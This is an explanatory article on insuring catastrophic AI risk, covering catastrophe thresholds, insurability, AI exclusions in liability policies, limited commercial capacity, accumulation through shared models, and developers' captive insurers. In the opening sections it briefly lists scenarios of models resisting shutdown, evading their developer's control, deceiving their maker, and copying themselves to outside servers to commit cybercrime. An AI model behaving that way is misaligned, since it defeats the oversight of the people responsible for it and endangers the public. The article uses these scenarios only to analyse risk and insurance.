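# Insuring catastrophic AI risk, and conflicts of interest between developers and their insurers

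## Catastrophic AI losses and the basics of insuring them

Insuring catastrophic AI risk means arranging how to pay people and businesses if an advanced AI system causes, or helps someone cause, a very large loss. It mainly concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer can buy cover from a commercial insurer, pay from its own funds, set up its own insurer, or share losses with its competitors. It can also turn to investors or the government to cover what nobody else will. These options differ in how much money they provide after an accident and how strongly they encourage the developer to prevent one. If the developer owns or finances its insurer, the insurer may be too lenient with the developer, or may run out of money in the same accident that drains the developer's funds.

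The AI developer Anthropic warned in the IPO prospectus it published in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much damage that the company could not get insurance for it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The dangers it listed include people misusing its models for weapons development and cyberattacks, and models that resist shutdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

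### What counts as a catastrophe

Lawmakers and insurers draw the line in different places. California's SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers enacted in September 2025, counts deaths, injuries and property damage. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of the following:

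- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the same two thresholds but does not count falls in share value as property loss.

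Insurers define a catastrophe only by the size and rarity of the loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the industry's threshold at roughly hundreds of millions of dollars. The report describes the shared data, standards and testing that AI insurance would need, and its authors include staff of insurers, brokers and AI developers. They expect losses in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers but not to exceed what insurers can pay. They call risks above about $50 billion "societal-scale", and private insurers will mostly refuse to cover these. For comparison, they put US losses at some tens of billions of dollars for the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage, about $150 billion for the attacks of September 11, 2001, and about $20 trillion for COVID-19.

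The two approaches can classify the same event differently. If an AI coding agent put a bug into widely used software and the resulting shutdowns cost $10 billion, any insurer would call it a catastrophe. But it would probably fall outside SB 53, because nobody built a weapon and the model neither committed a crime nor escaped control.

The main scenarios in the literature are these:

- A model gives a terrorist group the expertise to make and release a biological weapon.
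- Criminals or a hostile state use a model to find unknown software flaws and attack power grids, banks or hospitals.
- A model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.
- A defect in one developer's model reaches thousands of businesses at once through the products they have built on it.
- Large numbers of AI agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight, react to one another and set off a cascade of losses, much as trading algorithms have caused flash crashes.

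Some experts also warn of human extinction, which is beyond insurance because it would leave nobody to compensate.

### How a policy divides a loss

The insured is the party whose losses or legal liabilities a policy covers. It pays a premium, usually yearly, and the insurer promises to pay covered losses up to a limit. The insured normally bears the first part of each loss, called the retention. For large risks, several insurers each cover a layer, which is the part of the loss between two amounts.

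Suppose a developer has a retention of $1 billion and one insurer covers the layer between $1 billion and $5 billion. After a $6 billion loss the developer pays the first $1 billion and the insurer pays the next $4 billion. Nobody has promised the last $1 billion, so it falls back on the developer. The insurer may have protected itself by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If it had passed on $3 billion of its layer, the accident would cost it only $1 billion of its own money. (The sums are for illustration; today's AI policies have far lower limits.)

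A policy often has one limit for the whole year and a lower one for each claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives the example of a technology company with a $5 million per-claim limit. If a data breach affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer still owes at most $5 million, because the suits all come from one error and so count as one claim. A single faulty AI model could lead to lawsuits on a much larger scale, so whether they count as one claim can determine how much victims are paid.

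Policies also differ in whose loss they cover. First-party cover pays for damage to the insured's own systems, data, property or income. Liability cover pays when the insured is legally responsible for harming somebody else. In a catastrophe most of the harm would fall on outsiders, so the developer's liability cover would matter more than its first-party cover. But if a cyberattack using an AI model closed a hospital and a court found the developer not liable, the developer's insurer would owe the hospital nothing. The hospital would have to claim on its own first-party policy, if it had one that covered the event.

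### Whether insurers can cover such losses

A risk is insurable to the extent that insurers can cover it profitably at a price customers will pay. Trout and colleagues list five standard conditions for insurability, and catastrophic AI risk meets most of them poorly.

Insurers want many customers with independent losses, because that makes the yearly total predictable. If 8,000 companies each had an independent 0.2% chance of a loss each year, an insurer could expect about 16 losses a year, and between 12 and 20 in most years. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counts only about five to eight frontier AI companies under SB 53. Suppose eight developers each faced a 0.2% yearly chance of a $20 billion loss. Premiums equal to the expected losses would bring in $320 million a year, so a single loss would use up more than 62 years of premiums.

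Far more businesses use AI than develop it, but the users' losses are not independent. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could trigger claims on thousands of policies. Insurers call this accumulation risk. Developers can also suffer losses together, because a single technique for defeating safeguards might work on every company's models, and a single court ruling could widen liability for the whole industry.

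Losses should also be accidental. No insurer will cover a developer that sets out to do harm, but in the misuse scenarios someone else intends the harm, so for the developer the loss is still an accident. However, how often such losses occur depends on what attackers choose to do, and Trout and colleagues expect insurers to struggle with criminal misuse of AI as they have with cybercrime. Models may also act against their developers' wishes. Traditional policy wording does not make it adequately clear whether exclusions, the clauses that remove certain kinds of loss from the cover, apply when a model deceives the company that made it.

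To be insurable, a loss should also have a definite time, place, amount and cause. AI agents can fail silently, continuing to produce plausible but wrong output where ordinary software would crash. The fault may lie with the developer of the model, the company that built a product on it or the business that used the product. Determining who is at fault takes detailed logs and sometimes access to the model, which developers guard as a trade secret. When many agents from different companies interact, Trout thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for much of the harm, simply because it is hard to attribute. Developers' insurers would then not have to cover that harm, and its victims would go uncompensated.

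Insurers should be able to calculate the chance of loss, but for AI catastrophes they have almost no claims to calculate it from. The data they do collect quickly goes out of date, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish alone has been doubling roughly every four months. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expected insurers to respond by modelling the causes of accidents, as they had done for nuclear power. That history is somewhat encouraging. Nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which a later study found was the right order of magnitude, while a government report at the time put the figure at one per 20,000. But AI developers replace their models within months, whereas a reactor design stays in use for decades, so insurers would have to keep redoing the modelling.

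The last condition is an affordable premium. An insurer that promises $20 billion must be able to raise $20 billion, however unlikely the accident. If the accident has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $40 million a year. If investors asked for just 2% a year to keep the full sum available, that alone would cost $400 million a year, ten times the expected loss. Spreading the same capital over many unrelated risks lowers the cost, but this works poorly when one loss can dwarf all the insurer's other business. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and virtually none above.

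### Why a developer may take too little care

Even if insurers offered enough cover, a developer might not want it. A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) works out the consequences in a formal model, beginning with a person who has $30,000 and may cause $100,000 of harm. He can lose at most $30,000, so the remaining $70,000 does not affect how careful he is. He may take too few precautions, or take up an activity whose full cost exceeds its benefit. He also has little reason to insure, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses he would never have borne himself.

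Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares the level of care that is best for society with the level an injurer chooses. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident given that care, *h* the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. The injurer instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)min(*y*, *h*), in which the harm counts only up to the value of the injurer's assets.

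In a simplified example, an AI developer has $10 billion that a court could reach. Each year there is a 0.2% chance that its model causes an accident costing other people $20 billion. Precautions costing $15 million a year would cut that chance to 0.1%.

| Yearly figures | Without precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cost of precautions | $0 | $15 million |
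| Expected harm to others | $40 million | $20 million |
| Total cost to society | $40 million | $35 million |
| Expected damages the developer pays | $20 million | $10 million |
| Total cost to the developer | $20 million | $25 million |

The precautions save society an expected $20 million a year, more than they cost. They save the developer only $10 million, so it declines them. It would also turn down insurance, because even with a premium equal to the expected loss, full cover plus the precautions would cost it $35 million a year, compared with $20 million for doing neither.

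The example assumes a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about average monetary outcomes, and full liability, meaning that the developer owes the whole $20 billion whenever its model causes the accident. Under a negligence rule, by contrast, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. If the court treated the $15 million precautions as reasonable care, the developer would take them, because they cost less than the expected damages of $20 million. In Shavell's 1986 model, the problem is also generally milder under negligence. With a new technology, however, judges may not know which precautions were reasonable or whether the developer took them.

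A more technical objection is that victims cannot collect money a firm has already spent on care, which makes care cheaper for a firm close to bankruptcy. Shavell notes that this matters less the rarer the accident. In the example, the effect is worth 0.1% of $15 million, or $15,000 a year, which is too little to change the result.

Trout's more serious objection is that the model counts only the money a firm has today, when bankruptcy would also cost the owners their future profits. The developer in the example would take the precautions once it had more than $15 billion at stake, so adding $5 billion of expected future profits to its present assets would bring it to that point. In 2024, Trout had used judgment-proofness as a main argument for compulsory insurance. By 2025 he had concluded, to his own surprise, that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence probably distort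 developers' decisions more than judgment-proofness does. He still takes the effect seriously, and cites strong evidence for it from studies of environmental damage, including one of drilling companies.

The largest developers are now much richer than the one in the example. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, so it could pay for the example's $20 billion loss. The $10 billion developer represents a smaller company, or a rich one facing a proportionally larger accident. For Anthropic, a loss of about $260 billion would be twice its cash and short-term investments, the same ratio as in the example. The cost of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would exceed any developer's assets many times over.

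## What commercial insurers cover and where their limits lie

Most of the insurance that would pay for an AI accident today is in ordinary business policies that do not mention AI. The biggest developers carry the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber insurance, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. A few insurers also sell policies specifically for AI, but their limits are far below what a frontier developer could owe.

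### How existing policies respond to an AI accident

Suppose a software company sells an AI agent that runs the ventilation and fire controls of chemical plants. One day the agent switches off an alarm. The fire that follows injures people living nearby and destroys a neighbour's warehouse. The agent also emails the plant's personnel files to a stranger. The plant loses a month of production, and the software company's share price collapses. At least four kinds of policy could come into play:

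- General liability insurance pays when the insured injures outsiders or damages their property, and for some other wrongs such as defamation. It would normally pay the injured neighbours and the owner of the warehouse.
- Cyber insurance pays for data breaches and sometimes for income lost when computer systems fail. The software company's policy could cover claims over the personnel files, and the plant's own cyber or property policy might cover its lost production.
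- Professional liability insurance, which technology companies usually buy as "errors and omissions" cover, pays when faulty work costs a customer money. It could pay if the plant sued the software company over the lost production.
- Directors and officers insurance protects executives against claims about how they ran the company. It could pay if shareholders sued them for exaggerating what the agent could do.

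*“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), a guide from the law firm Jones Day, sorts AI losses in much the same way and concludes that traditional policies should cover many of them. But the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re points out that product liability insurance does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. Older exclusions that don't mention AI can also apply to AI claims. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that insurers may invoke broad exclusions for cyber incidents, data or professional services, especially where an AI system plays a part in a security breach. If a hacker had tampered with the agent before the fire, the general liability insurer might invoke such an exclusion and refuse to pay for the warehouse.

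The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI loss with eight kinds of business policy. Cover was available in only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited in another nine, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. This count overstates the gap, because a victim needs only one policy to pay, and a directors and officers policy, for example, is not meant to cover a burned warehouse. But for some of the AI losses in the comparison, none of the eight kinds of policy pays.

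### Silent and affirmative cover

Cover for AI losses is silent when a policy neither expressly includes nor excludes them, so the insurer owes payment only if the loss fits the policy's general terms. Cover is affirmative when the insurer expressly promises to pay for AI losses. Hindustan Times reported that Aon, a large insurance broker, estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is silent.

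Silent cover can benefit the policyholder, since many older policies have broad terms and no AI exclusion. But the insurer has collected no premium for the AI risk and may not know it has taken it on. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. Insurers may also overestimate how well their policyholders manage these risks. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

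These warnings come partly from people with a commercial interest in AI insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup. Some industry figures call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to promote AI policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

The affirmative policies on sale vary a good deal. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes three. The reinsurer Munich Re guarantees that an AI system will perform to an agreed standard. Armilla sells cover that requires ongoing checks of the model's quality. Testudo covers businesses that use generative AI against lawsuits, including copyright and bodily injury claims.

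An affirmative policy can still exclude the accidents that matter most to a frontier developer. Some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the insured cannot explain, as Bloomberg Law notes. Anthropic acknowledges that developers cannot fully control any given model output. A developer whose model escaped its testing environment and attacked other companies' computers would struggle to claim under either kind of policy.

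### The spread of AI exclusions

The standard exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes policy wording for much of the American market. ISO published them in July 2025 for use from January 2026, and insurers can choose whether to add them. Two of the forms change the whole general liability policy:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. "Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some privacy claims.
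- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury, so the insurer still pays for people hurt and property destroyed.

A narrower form, CG 35 08, removes injury and damage from the separate cover for products and finished work.

The forms define generative AI as a learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The agent in the chemical plant would fit this definition if it ran on a language model. The software company's insurer would still owe money for the fire if the policy carried CG 40 48, but would probably owe nothing if it carried CG 40 47. A frontier developer has even more to lose because generative AI is its main product. The broad form would remove most of the general liability cover it needs for harm done by its models.

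The words "arising out of" also matter, because a loss can arise out of AI that played only a small part in it. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for a single cost estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. A later claim on that job could still fall within the exclusion. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed even wider wording, which would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS notes that the insurer could invoke this exclusion if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved.

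A widely circulated count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace that searched state insurance filings up to July 31, 2026. Bloomberg Law describes them as exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies. Rosanes reports more fully that the search found 4,078 records in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were already in force, and that they covered several kinds of policy besides general liability. Each record concerns one state, so an insurer that filed the same form in 40 states would presumably count 40 times. The count therefore does not show how many businesses have lost cover.

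State insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses, according to reporting by The Information cited by CSIS. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported that it was unclear how widely insurers were using them. AIG, for example, automatically adopts ISO's standard forms but has said it has no current plans to apply the AI exclusion.

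CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important de facto regulator of AI in the United States, and that they regulate "by withdrawal", because for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. This is plausible for a small contractor whose clients demand proof of insurance, but less convincing for frontier developers. Anthropic told investors that its insurance might be inadequate, yet its share offering reportedly drew orders for six times the shares available.

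Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, opposed AI exclusions in October 2026. Nick Studer, who heads its brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more uncertainty and disputes. Marsh said it would recommend that clients seek cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed such exclusions. As Saini reported in *Les exclusions générales relatives à l'IA dans les polices d'assurance*, Studer also argued that it will become impossible to separate AI from the chain of causes behind any loss. If he is right, an exclusion for everything that arises out of AI could eventually remove much of the cover that businesses buy for fires, injuries and professional mistakes. Marsh acts for the buyers of insurance, so its objection is to be expected. It did accept in the letter that AI agents and autonomous decisions create some new exposures,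 which brokers, insurers and clients would need to work out together.

### How much cover a developer can buy

Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers up to $50 million, and according to CSIS, specialist insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per insured. If a developer's model caused a $20 billion accident, $50 million would pay for 0.25% of it. Even that payment would not be certain, because a guarantee that a model will perform accurately may not cover a terrorist's misuse of the model.

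The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with Aon's help, the highest reported figure for any frontier developer. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that the figure is disputed, and OpenAI may have changed its insurance since. If the figure is right, the cover would pay at most 1.5% of a $20 billion loss. It would also fall short of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, a large but not catastrophic loss. Both companies have considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits and have reportedly explored setting up a captive insurer.

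These limits are low compared with those for established risks such as property damage, for which a single large company can buy several billion dollars of cover. A lack of demand does not seem to be the reason. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and has reason to talk up the demand, but his account is some evidence against the idea that developers would decline insurance because they could never pay for a catastrophe anyway.

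According to CBS News, Anthropic said in the registration statement for its 2026 share offering that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI incident. Dividing the risk into layers and finding an insurer for each might therefore not work. Anthropic also described the market for AI insurance as "nascent and evolving", according to National Law Review, and said it might be unable to obtain some cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

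Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, so the statement is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about the insurance market, because Anthropic is one of the few companies that would try to buy this cover. Its account also agrees with what brokers report. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers.

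### Accumulation through shared models

One loss of $400 million would be manageable for insurers, in Kalinich's view, but a mistake by an AI provider that led to thousands of related claims at once would not be, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

Suppose insurers cover 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $2 million AI loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, there will almost always be between 70 and 130 claims a year, and their total cost will average $200 million a year.

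Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and that only a defect in it can cause a loss. The chance for each business is still 1%, and the average cost is still $200 million a year. But nobody claims in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year all the businesses claim at once, for a total of $20 billion. Each policy looks small and safe by itself, but signing up more businesses that use the model only increases the loss in the bad year.

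Reinsurance usually spreads losses across places and industries. An earthquake in California does not damage buildings in Germany, so a reinsurer can use premiums from Germany to pay claims in California. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that a fault in a widely used model could cause losses in many countries and sectors at once. A reinsurer covering many insurers might then receive claims from all of them. To measure this exposure, an insurer would have to know which models its customers use, and CSIS says insurers cannot see this.

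Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the models until they can manage the accumulation of such losses. This exclusion would protect insurers and might make them more willing to cover other AI losses, but it would leave businesses without cover for a failure that could hit them all at once.

Those businesses could recover little from the developer either. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS, and other developers have comparable terms. A firm that paid $100,000 over that period and lost $2 million because of a defect in the model could recover at most $100,000. The main exception is for intellectual property claims, against which developers promise to protect their customers. The cap does not bind people who never signed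 the contract, such as the neighbours of the chemical plant, so a developer's largest uninsured liabilities would probably be to them rather than to its customers.

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines how well the insurance market fits the losses that have occurred so far. It draws on AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings to assess whether insurers were responding with exclusions, other policy changes, affirmative cover or silence. Misinformation dominated the incidents, and intellectual property disputes dominated the lawsuits. The report also identifies five mechanisms through which AI could produce accumulation losses across different lines of insurance.

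Losses that accumulate across lines of insurance matter because insurers often manage each line separately. If the fault in the chemical plant's agent appeared at hundreds of plants, insurers would receive claims under general liability, cyber, professional liability, and directors and officers policies. An insurer that had set a prudent maximum for each line could still face ruinous total losses.

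The filings RAND studied come from the admitted market, which consists of state-licensed insurers that generally file their policy wording with regulators. Many very large or unusual risks go to insurers outside that market, so the filings may reveal little about the policies that frontier developers hold. The incidents and lawsuits are also a poor guide to catastrophes. An insurer could learn a great deal from them about false statements and copyright, but almost nothing about the chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon.

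### Whether capacity will grow as it did for cyber

Optimists cite cyber insurance as a precedent for AI. General policies once covered cyber losses without naming them, but insurers later excluded those losses and began selling separate cyber policies. Insurers misjudged the risk in the 2010s and suffered large losses, according to Semafor, but they adapted by raising premiums, narrowing their cover and building better models. Trout and colleagues think AI insurance could follow a similar path faster. They expect that by 2030 businesses could buy insurance that explicitly covers AI agents, with limits in the billions, if insurers cooperate on shared data, standards and testing.

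CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. Insurers were already selling separate cyber policies when ISO addressed cyber risk in general liability, so businesses could buy coverage while the market matured. Rosanes reports, however, that Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI product in the admitted market for the contractors it studied.

AI is also changing faster than cyber risk did. If the length of tasks AI agents can handle keeps doubling every four months, agents at the end of a one-year policy will handle tasks eight times as long as agents could at the start. Past losses also vary widely, and the cases CSIS lists range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's invented refund policy cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. An average of such cases is little help in setting premiums.

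Trout and colleagues accept that conventional methods will lag behind. They propose relying less on past claims and more on tests of the current system, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks. An insurer could measure how often an agent makes a costly mistake and adjust the premium when the developer releases a new version. This should work best for frequent errors, which show up in a reasonable number of tests. A catastrophe that depends on a rare failure or a determined attacker is much harder to price this way.

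The small number of frontier developers may be a bigger obstacle to insuring such catastrophes than the speed at which AI changes. Even if AI stopped changing, insurers would probably see too few catastrophes to learn from. The cyber precedent therefore gives more reason to expect wider cover for businesses that use AI than for frontier developers facing a $20 billion loss. Trout and colleagues make a similar distinction, and for the most extreme risks they look beyond ordinary insurance to a mutual for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

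## Self-insurance and captive insurers

A developer has to pay for any losses it does not insure. This is self-insurance, and it often happens without a plan. Anthropic warned that it might be unable to insure some losses, and it would have to cover those from its own funds whether or not it had prepared for them.

A developer can pay its own losses in three ways:

- It can use its general funds, setting nothing aside and paying claims from whatever cash it has, or can borrow, when they arrive.
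- It can create a dedicated reserve by earmarking a sum for future claims.
- It can set up a captive, which is an insurance company that it owns. The captive sells the developer a policy and pays the claims.

General funds cost nothing to arrange, and the developer can spend the money on salaries and chips until an accident happens. But the money may then be gone when victims need it. A reserve is only slightly safer, because the board that created it can later spend it on something else. American accounting rules let a company record a liability only once a loss is probable and the company can estimate it, so a reserve for an accident that has not happened is just cash the company has earmarked. If the company went bankrupt, its lenders and suppliers could claim that cash alongside the victims, unless the company had put it in a trust beyond their reach. A captive's money is harder to divert,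 because the captive is a separate legal entity with its own regulator, capital and contracts.

### What AI companies have disclosed

OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money as a reserve to expand its insurance cover, according to two people with knowledge of the matter cited in an October 2025 Financial Times report, republished as *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Only one of them said that the company had also discussed a captive. OpenAI had raised nearly $60 billion by then, but a substantial part of that depended on a corporate restructuring. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

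The same report said that Anthropic was partly using its own funds to cover potential settlements. Anthropic had raised $32 billion at that point, according to Semafor, so its $1.5 billion copyright settlement equalled almost 5% of the total. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held most of it, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the same settlement would have been about 1%. Anthropic can therefore now realistically pay for large lawsuits from its general funds, but not for the largest catastrophes.

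OpenAI has since advertised for someone to set up and lead its insurance function. According to its undated job posting, *Head of Insurance and Risk Management*, the person will lead the evaluation of captives, including whether one is feasible, where to base it and how much capital to give it. OpenAI wants candidates with substantial experience of setting up and running captives. This suggests that it takes the idea seriously but had not settled on a structure when it wrote the posting. The documents for its stock market listing may eventually give more detail. OpenAI filed a draft confidentially in May 2026, so its full list of risks remains private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

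SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026, says more directly in its *S-1/A*, an amended share-offering document, that it relies on its own funds to cover losses and liabilities from cyber incidents. It also lists errors by AI agents among the new risks that its AI work creates. Intelligent Insurer's *Flying naked* (2026) describes paying losses out of pocket as a tradition at Elon Musk's companies. According to Moneywise, SpaceX does not usually insure its satellites, payloads or launch vehicles either. That is reasonable for a rich company, because a lost satellite can cost it no more than the satellite was worth, but there is no such limit on the harm an AI model can do to outsiders.

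Older technology companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Google have already used captives for liabilities such as cyber incidents and social media, according to a summary of *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Captives are better suited to claims like these, which large technology companies can expect fairly regularly, than to a single rare and enormous loss.

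### How a captive works

The developer in the $20 billion example has $10 billion of assets. Suppose it wants a captive to cover the first $1 billion of its liability for an accident caused by its model. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. The developer chooses a domicile, the state or country that will license and supervise the captive. Vermont, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands are popular. It compares their capital rules, taxes and regulators.
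2. It applies for a licence with a business plan and an actuary's estimate of the losses. Vermont requires at least $250,000 of capital for a pure captive, which covers only its owner and the owner's affiliates. The regulator can demand more, and surely would for a $1 billion policy.
3. The captive issues the policy and charges the parent a premium. With a 0.2% yearly chance of an accident, the expected cost of $1 billion of cover is $2 million a year. Premiums of $2 million would take 500 years to add up to $1 billion, so the parent has to put in nearly all the money at the start, as capital.
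4. The captive invests its capital and premiums. If an accident happens, it records a reserve for the claims it expects to pay. It should hold assets that would keep their value after the accident, such as government bonds. A loan to the parent would be worth least just when victims needed the money.
5. If a law or contract requires a policy from a locally licensed insurer, the developer finds a fronting insurer. This is a commercial insurer that issues the policy, charges a fee and passes most or all of the risk to the captive through reinsurance.
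6. The captive can buy reinsurance of its own for losses larger than it could pay.
7. After an accident, the captive, or a claims firm it hires, checks the claims and pays them. Under a fronted policy the fronting insurer pays the claimants and then collects from the captive.
8. If there is no accident, premiums and investment income build up, and the captive can return some of the surplus to the parent as a dividend. The regulator may have to approve the payment.

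Fronting gives claimants some protection against a weak captive, because the fronting insurer owes them the money even if the captive cannot pay. The fronting insurer therefore usually demands collateral from the captive, such as a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay on the captive's behalf. For a $1 billion policy, it would probably want security for close to the full amount, since one accident could use up the whole limit. The developer would then be paying a fee to use a licensed insurer's name while still supplying almost all the money.

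The premium in step 3 depends on an estimate that nobody can check against past accidents. An outside insurer would lose its own money if it set the price too low, but a captive has less reason to avoid underpricing because its owner is also its customer. The owner's influence can bias both the price and the handling of claims.

### When a captive counts as insurance for tax purposes

A company that pays its own liability losses can generally deduct them from its taxable income only when it pays the victims. A company that buys insurance can usually deduct the premium for the year the policy covers, even if no accident happens. Many companies have therefore tried to deduct the premiums they pay to their own captives, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has often challenged them in court.

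The basic tests for whether an arrangement is insurance come from a Supreme Court case about life insurance, *Helvering v. Le Gierse* (1941). Shortly before her death, an 80-year-old woman paid an insurer about $27,000 in total for a life insurance policy that would pay $25,000 when she died and an annuity that would pay her an income while she lived. An early death would cost the insurer money on the policy but save it money on the annuity, so the insurer took no real risk on how long she lived. The Court held that this was not insurance, because insurance involves both shifting a risk and distributing it.

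Risk shifting, also called risk transfer, moves the loss from the insured to the insurer. Risk distribution means that the insurer pools enough independent risks for the premiums from all of them to cover the losses on a few. Courts also ask whether the arrangement looks like ordinary insurance, in which the insurer has enough capital, charges reasonable premiums and actually pays claims.

A parent company that buys insurance from its own captive has trouble showing that it has transferred risk. In *Clougherty Packing Co. v. Commissioner* (1987), a meat packer had bought cover for workplace injuries from a commercial insurer, which passed the first $100,000 of each claim to the packer's captive. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, looked at the company's own balance sheet and reasoned that each dollar the captive paid out reduced the value of the company's stake in the captive by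 a dollar. The company still bore the loss, so it could not deduct the part of the premium that went to the captive.

Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, applied the same reasoning to a hospital company in *Humana Inc. v. Commissioner* (1989) but reached a different result for the company's subsidiaries. They owned no shares in the captive, so its losses did not reduce their assets, and the court allowed the premiums for their cover to be deducted. An AI developer might copy this structure by placing its models in one subsidiary and its captive in another. The arrangement might pass the risk transfer test, although the parent would own both companies and still suffer any loss.

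Risk distribution would be harder to show. In *Rent-A-Center v. Commissioner* (2014), the US Tax Court accepted a captive that covered more than 2,600 stores, 14,000 employees and 7,000 vehicles. A crash in one town did not make an injury in another more likely, so the captive could predict its yearly losses fairly well. The same court rejected a captive in *Avrahami v. Commissioner* (2017), partly because it covered too few risks, mainly those of a family's three jewellery stores and some related businesses. The IRS takes a stricter view in Revenue Ruling 2005-40, where it concluded that even a large fleet of vehicles does not distribute risk if a single policyholder owns the whole fleet, because that policyholder's premiums would pay for its own losses.

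A captive that covered one developer's catastrophic accident would have one policyholder and, in effect, one risk, so it would probably fail on either view. Writing separate policies for ten subsidiaries would not help much if they all used the same model and one failure triggered all ten policies.

The captive could try to fix this by also insuring outsiders. In *Harper Group v. Commissioner* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling that a captive distributed its risk when roughly 30% of its premiums came from unrelated customers. But the captive in the example charges its parent only $2 million a year for a $1 billion policy, so it could reach 30% by collecting less than $1 million from outsiders. A court might not accept that as real risk distribution, because the captive's largest possible loss would still come almost entirely from its parent.

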